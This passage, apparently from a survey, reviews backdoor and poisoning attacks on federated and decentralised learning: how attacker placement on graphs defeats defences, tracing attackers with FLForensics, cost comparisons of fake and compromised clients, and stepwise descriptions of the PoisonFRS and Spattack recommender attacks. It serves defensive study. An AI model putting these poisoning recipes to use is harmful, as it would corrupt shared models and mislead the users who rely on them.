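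The retest is weaker evidence against BALANCE itself, because it used $\gamma=1.5$ and $\kappa=0.5$. Under those settings, a node accepts a neighbour's model that differs from its own by up to 150% of its own model's length at the start of training and 91% at the end. A model of all zeros differs by 100%, so nodes would accept it for the first four fifths of training. The nodes also gave accepted neighbours three quarters of the weight instead of half. A fair test of BALANCE would use the same two sets of positions with the default limit. A quiet backdoor might still pass a tight limit, since its model can stay close to honest ones, but the retest didn't cover that case.

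### Why the local share of attackers matters

Both columns in the retest have four attackers among 20 nodes, or 20%. Honest nodes don't average with the whole network, however, and the share among their own neighbours can be very different. A ring shows this most simply:

| Attackers' positions on a ring of 20 | Honest nodes with one malicious neighbour | Honest nodes with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 |
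| 1, 6, 11, 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, three honest nodes receive messages only from attackers, so comparing neighbours cannot protect them, even though 80% of the network is honest.

Fang and colleagues found the same with older defences. One defence takes the median of the neighbours' models, parameter by parameter. With four attackers among 20 nodes and ten neighbours per node, it held the backdoor to 1% at the worst-affected honest node. On the ring, with the same number of attackers, the backdoor reached 100%. A ring node has only two neighbours, and the median of two numbers is their average, so the defence was equivalent to plain averaging.

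They also compared three random graphs, again with four attackers among 20 nodes. The backdoor's highest success rate against trimmed averaging, which discards extreme values, was 1% when 16% or 22% of links joined an attacker to an honest node, and 60% when 32% did. Against BALANCE with its default limit, it was 1% in all three graphs. The graphs also differed in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of placement less well than moving the attackers within one network does.

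He, Karimireddy and Jaggi put the local share at the centre of their analysis of ClippedGossip, as Gabrielli and Tolomei describe it. Their measure for a node is the share of its averaging weight that malicious neighbours control:

$$\delta_i=\sum_{k\in\mathcal B\cap\mathcal N_i} w_{ik}$$

Here $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, $\mathcal B$ is the set of malicious nodes, and $\delta_i$ is the total weight node $i$ gives its malicious neighbours. ClippedGossip pulls a distant model towards the node's own until the two are at most a fixed distance $\tau$ apart, instead of rejecting it. Together, the malicious neighbours can move the node by at most $\delta_i\tau$ in one round of averaging. This limit doesn't depend on the overall share of attackers. On a ring where every model gets a weight of one third, one malicious neighbour can move a node by up to $\tau/3$ per round,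 and two can move it by up to $2\tau/3$.

A defender with particular nodes to protect should calculate this number. A single attacker among 20 nodes is 5% of the network, but on a ring it is half the neighbours of each node beside it. Adding links to trusted nodes lowers $\delta_i$ and gives a filter more honest models to compare. It can also open new routes for poison from further away, so the defender should recalculate the target's total exposure. The guarantee that Fang and colleagues prove for BALANCE requires the honest nodes to stay connected to one another when the attackers are removed. On a ring, that is true only when all the attackers are next to one another.

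Similarity rules have a further weakness that depends on placement. They compare neighbours' models with the node's own, which makes sense if the threat comes from outside. Under direct placement, however, the target's own model was trained on poisoned data. The rule can't remove that poison, and it may reject clean neighbours whose models would have diluted it. A hybrid attacker could do better still, since the models closest to a poisoned target's own might be those of other poisoned nodes. These consequences follow from the rule, but neither Fang and colleagues nor Gabrielli and Tolomei measured them, because both count only honest nodes.

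### Tracing an error back to its source

The remaining check starts after the harm has happened. Jia and colleagues designed a method called FLForensics for a server that has found an input which the finished model gets wrong because of an attack. During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates at intervals. Afterwards it gives each client $i$ a score for how much its updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

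$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part. In round $t$, $w_t$ is the shared model, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The loss $\ell(x,y;w_t)$ is low when the model gives input $x$ the wrong label $y$, so a client that lowered this loss gets a high score.

An honest client can also score highly. Suppose the attacker wants triggered images classified as cats. An honest client with thousands of real cat pictures will also push many inputs towards "cat". The server therefore calculates a second score for a random input with the same label. The honest client tends to score highly on both, while the attacker scores highly only on the triggered image. The server groups the clients by their two scores and flags the groups with a low ratio of second score to first.

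In the main tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious. Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics wrongly accused 0–3.8% of honest clients and missed 0–12.5% of malicious ones. Using only the first score typically raised the share of honest clients accused to 10–13%. In one case where tracing missed a tenth of the attackers, retraining without the accused clients still cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. Storage for 100 clients and 150 saved rounds took about 15 gigabytes, a modest amount for a server.

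FLForensics needs the attack to be effective. When the trigger was so small that the backdoor almost never worked, the method missed every malicious client and wrongly flagged an eighth of the honest ones. Indirect placement often does little damage, and a weak indirect attack may leave too little evidence to trace, although the defender also has less reason to trace it.

All these tests used one shared model, so they don't compare placements. In principle, tracing is the best of these checks for exposing indirect placement, because it starts from the error at the target and scores every client that contributed to it, wherever that client is. It could also separate the two kinds of source in a hybrid attack, provided both sent updates to the server.

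In personalised systems, direct placement could be harder for the server to detect than indirect placement, which is the reverse of the usual expectation. Under direct placement, the damage from private fine-tuning or in private layers never reaches the server, so the server can't score it. An indirect source, however, can only reach the target by sending its influence through the server. Only the target can find the private damage, by checking its own records or by comparing its final model with the shared one on clean examples.

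## Threat-model studies: which nodes an attacker can reach, and at what cost

In the experiments that compare placements, each attacker has about the same number of sources, as though every node were equally easy to corrupt, but real attackers can reach some nodes more easily than others. The fake accounts that Zhao and colleagues described for indirect attacks on recommender systems may be much cheaper than hacked ones. If they are cheap enough, indirect placement could do more damage for the same money, even though each source does less.

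### How cheap an indirect source has to be

The damage figures of Sun and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Suppose $k$ direct sources raise the targets' error by $D$ and $k$ indirect sources raise it by $I$. A direct source costs $c_d$ and an indirect one $c_i$. If damage grows in proportion to the number of sources, the attacker gets $D/(k\,c_d)$ per unit of money from direct placement and $I/(k\,c_i)$ from indirect placement. The indirect attack is the better buy when

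$$\frac{c_i}{c_d}<\frac{I}{D}$$

The table gives this break-even price as a fraction of the price of a direct source. The range shows how the break-even price changes if the true indirect effect is up to two standard errors from the measured one. A zero means that indirect sources might not be worth buying at any price.

| Dataset | Break-even price | Range | Non-target nodes available |
|---|---|---|---|
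| Landmine | 1/5 | 1/10 to 1/3 | 14 or 15 |
| Parkinson-Motor | 1/11 | 1/235 to 1/5 | 21 |
| Parkinson-Total | 1/26 | 0 to 1/12 | 21 |
| Human Activity | 1/31 | 0 to 1/10 | 15 |
| EndAD | 1/49 | 0 to 1/11 | 3 |

In the earlier example of six clinics, a well-guarded hospital took three times as much effort to compromise as an open clinic. That difference would not be enough to favour indirect placement on any of these datasets.

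The last column also shows that an indirect attacker can run out of nodes to poison. A break-even price of 1/49 also means that matching one direct source takes 49 indirect sources, and EndAD has only three non-target clinics. By the same linear estimate, poisoning one target clinic raises the average error by about 7 points, while poisoning all three non-targets raises it by 0.4. On the phone data, poisoning all 15 non-targets does about half as much damage as poisoning one target. Only Landmine and the Parkinson's motor score have enough non-targets to match even one direct source.

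Choosing well-linked sources instead of random ones would raise the break-even price. An attacker who created fake accounts would not be limited by the number of existing ones, but a new account can't do harm until it is linked to the target. In a system that learns the relationships between nodes, the attacker would have to fill the account with data that makes it look related to the target. Sun and colleagues did not test this. All their sources were existing nodes that kept their clean data.

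### What fake accounts have achieved

Federated recommender systems are the natural place to test the idea. In *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024) attacked systems in which each user keeps a private list of numbers describing their tastes. The server shares a similar list for every item, called its embedding, and users send back changes to the embeddings.

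Their attack, PoisonFRS, promotes one item to as many genuine users as possible. It needs no ratings from anyone:

1. The attacker averages all the item embeddings. Most items are unpopular, so the five items least aligned with this average are probably popular ones.
2. The attacker averages those five embeddings and multiplies the result by ten. This is the embedding the promoted item should end up with.
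3. In each round, the fake users send changes that pull the promoted item towards that embedding. They also send changes to some other items, to look like ordinary users.

In a Yelp dataset with 14,575 users, about seven fake accounts (0.05% of the total) put the target item in the top five recommendations of 73% of the genuine users who had not already interacted with it. With the same share of fake accounts, the figure was at least 99% on three other datasets.

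Fake users who only supplied false ratings and then trained normally were far less effective. At 0.05% they reached almost nobody, and with ten times as many accounts they reached at most 3% of users under plain averaging. This is the closest test of the attacker Zhao and colleagues describe, who provides crafted feedback and doesn't touch the software. It isn't conclusive, because these rating attacks came from research on centralised systems and nobody had optimised them against this one. Still, easily obtained access achieved very little by itself, and false updates did nearly all the damage.

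The choice of item probably helped PoisonFRS too. Yin and colleagues always promoted the item with the fewest ratings, and when the server updates an item, it combines changes only from the users who sent changes to that item. Fake accounts that make up a tiny share of all users could therefore outnumber the genuine users who update that item. This would also explain why the attack usually worked just as well when the server took the median of the changes instead of the average.

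PoisonFRS targets all users, but an attacker may want to reach only some of them. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) defines the target group as users who have interacted with every item on a chosen list. For example, an attacker who wants to sell supplements to older people might list medications and walking canes. The malicious clients create two groups of imaginary users, one that likes the listed items and one that likes random items. They then alter the promoted item's embedding so that it appeals to the first group but not the second.

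This is close to indirect placement with named targets. Yan and colleagues report strong effects on the target group and little effect on other users when only 0.1% of users are malicious. Indirect attackers seldom know the targets' data, a difficulty raised in theory, but this attacker gets around it by guessing the data from what the items are. However, the malicious clients also send false updates, and neither study measured what the same effort would achieve from the targets' own accounts.

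### What a fake or hacked client costs

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, estimate the price of genuine and fake clients. They assume that an attacker can rent a hacked device, such as a traffic camera, for $1, and that one device in a hundred runs the application under attack. The attacker therefore has to rent 100 devices, for $100, to find one genuine client with real data, while any device can serve as a fake client for $1.

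They also propose a "hybrid adversary" who compromises a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The table shows the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 20% of clients were malicious and the server used the median. Guessing would score 10%.

| Genuine clients compromised | Fake clients added | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
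|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |

One compromised client was enough for the fake clients to do close to the full damage, even though it held no images from three of the ten classes. But the attack methods also differed. The purely fake attackers pulled the shared model towards a random model, while the others used a stronger method that tailors the update to the server's defence. Some of the drop from 32.8% to 13.3% may therefore come from the method rather than the data.

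A price ratio of 1 to 100 is below the measured break-even price on all five of Sun and colleagues' datasets, so fake accounts would be the better buy at these prices. But the prices are assumptions, and the $100 buys some client with the application, not a particular one. An attacker who wants to damage clinic A can't count on finding it among rented devices. Direct access to a named target could cost far more than $100, or very little if the attacker already works there.

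### How many nodes an attacker could plausibly hold

Fake clients are easy for an attacker to use only if the system lets them in. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which has co-authors at Google, assumes that large deployed systems keep fake clients out. It argues that a provider who can't stop millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. *XFED* also notes that fake clients are less viable where a system verifies its participants.

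The remaining option is to control genuine devices. Earlier studies often assumed that attackers control 20% to 50% of clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues list what such an attacker would need, including either phones at about $25 each or access to a large undetected botnet. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with those resources could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

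They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. The next table shows the accuracy of a shared model at those limits, with plain averaging and no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
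|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Even the small losses from data poisoning depend on the generous assumption that each poisoned client can hold up to 100 times as much data as an average client. At that limit, 0.1% of clients would hold about 9% of all the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping how much data each client may contribute was a highly effective defence.

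In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a much larger share realistic, between 1% and 10%, provided the server picks clients at random. They object to experiments that put a fixed number of attackers in every round. If a server draws 10 of 100 clients at a time, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.

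Chen and colleagues simulated backdoors under realistic conditions. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, but they were much weaker or less stable on tables of hospital and shopping records. Clients in the realistic runs also had more varied data and less reliable connections, so the attackers' smaller presence may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 listed no protection against poisoning.

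These percentages limit an attacker who wants to harm everyone through a shared model, but they don't measure how easily an attacker can reach a *chosen* node. Someone who can reach three target phones out of a billion can use direct placement whatever the limit is, because three phones are a negligible share. The percentages matter more for indirect placement, which may need many sources to do noticeable harm.

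Percentages are also of little use when the participants are a few organisations, since one clinic in six is already 17%. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this setting with 50 clients and one shared model, and found data poisoning completely ineffective. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because the participants are under contract and professionals maintain the software. *XFED* likewise calls attacks unrealistic if they need several organisations to collude. Neither argument rules out a single clinic unknowingly accepting bad images from an outside contributor.

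Real incidents could show which nodes attackers choose, but none of these studies describes an attack on a deployed federated system. Attackers did poison Gmail's spam filter by sending emails to mistrain it, but this gives no evidence about the choice between direct and indirect nodes. Yan and colleagues cite Cambridge Analytica's targeting of particular voters as evidence that manipulators prefer to target subgroups. The case shows a motive for choosing targets, but the firm used Facebook to reach voters, not to poison a model.

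### When "direct" and "hybrid" mean something else

Threat-model studies often define direct, indirect and hybrid placement differently, which makes their results easy to misread. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues take the three categories from Sun and colleagues but define them by whether the attacker has access to the target nodes, so they class most published attacks as direct. Yet their description of an indirect attack includes malicious clients that train on bad data to poison a shared model, which then reaches the targets, and a great many published attacks work this way.

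The label depends on who counts as a target. If clinic D poisons a model that all six clinics share, the placement is partial direct when the attacker wants to harm all six, and indirect when the attacker wants to harm only the other five. The survey's remark therefore doesn't show that researchers have mostly tested poison placed inside the targets, let alone that such poison works better.

The hybrid adversary of Mozaffari and colleagues is even easier to misread, because "hybrid" here means a mixture of compromised and fake clients, whether or not any of them is a target. All the malicious clients send false updates to one shared model, so if the targets are the honest clients, every row of the price table is an indirect attack. The $500 attack therefore doesn't show that the kind of hybrid attack Sun and colleagues tested, which did roughly half as much damage as direct attacks, can match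 the strongest attack at a fortieth of the price.

A reader comparing such results with placement experiments has to ignore the label and check which nodes held the poisoned data and which nodes' models the researchers tested.
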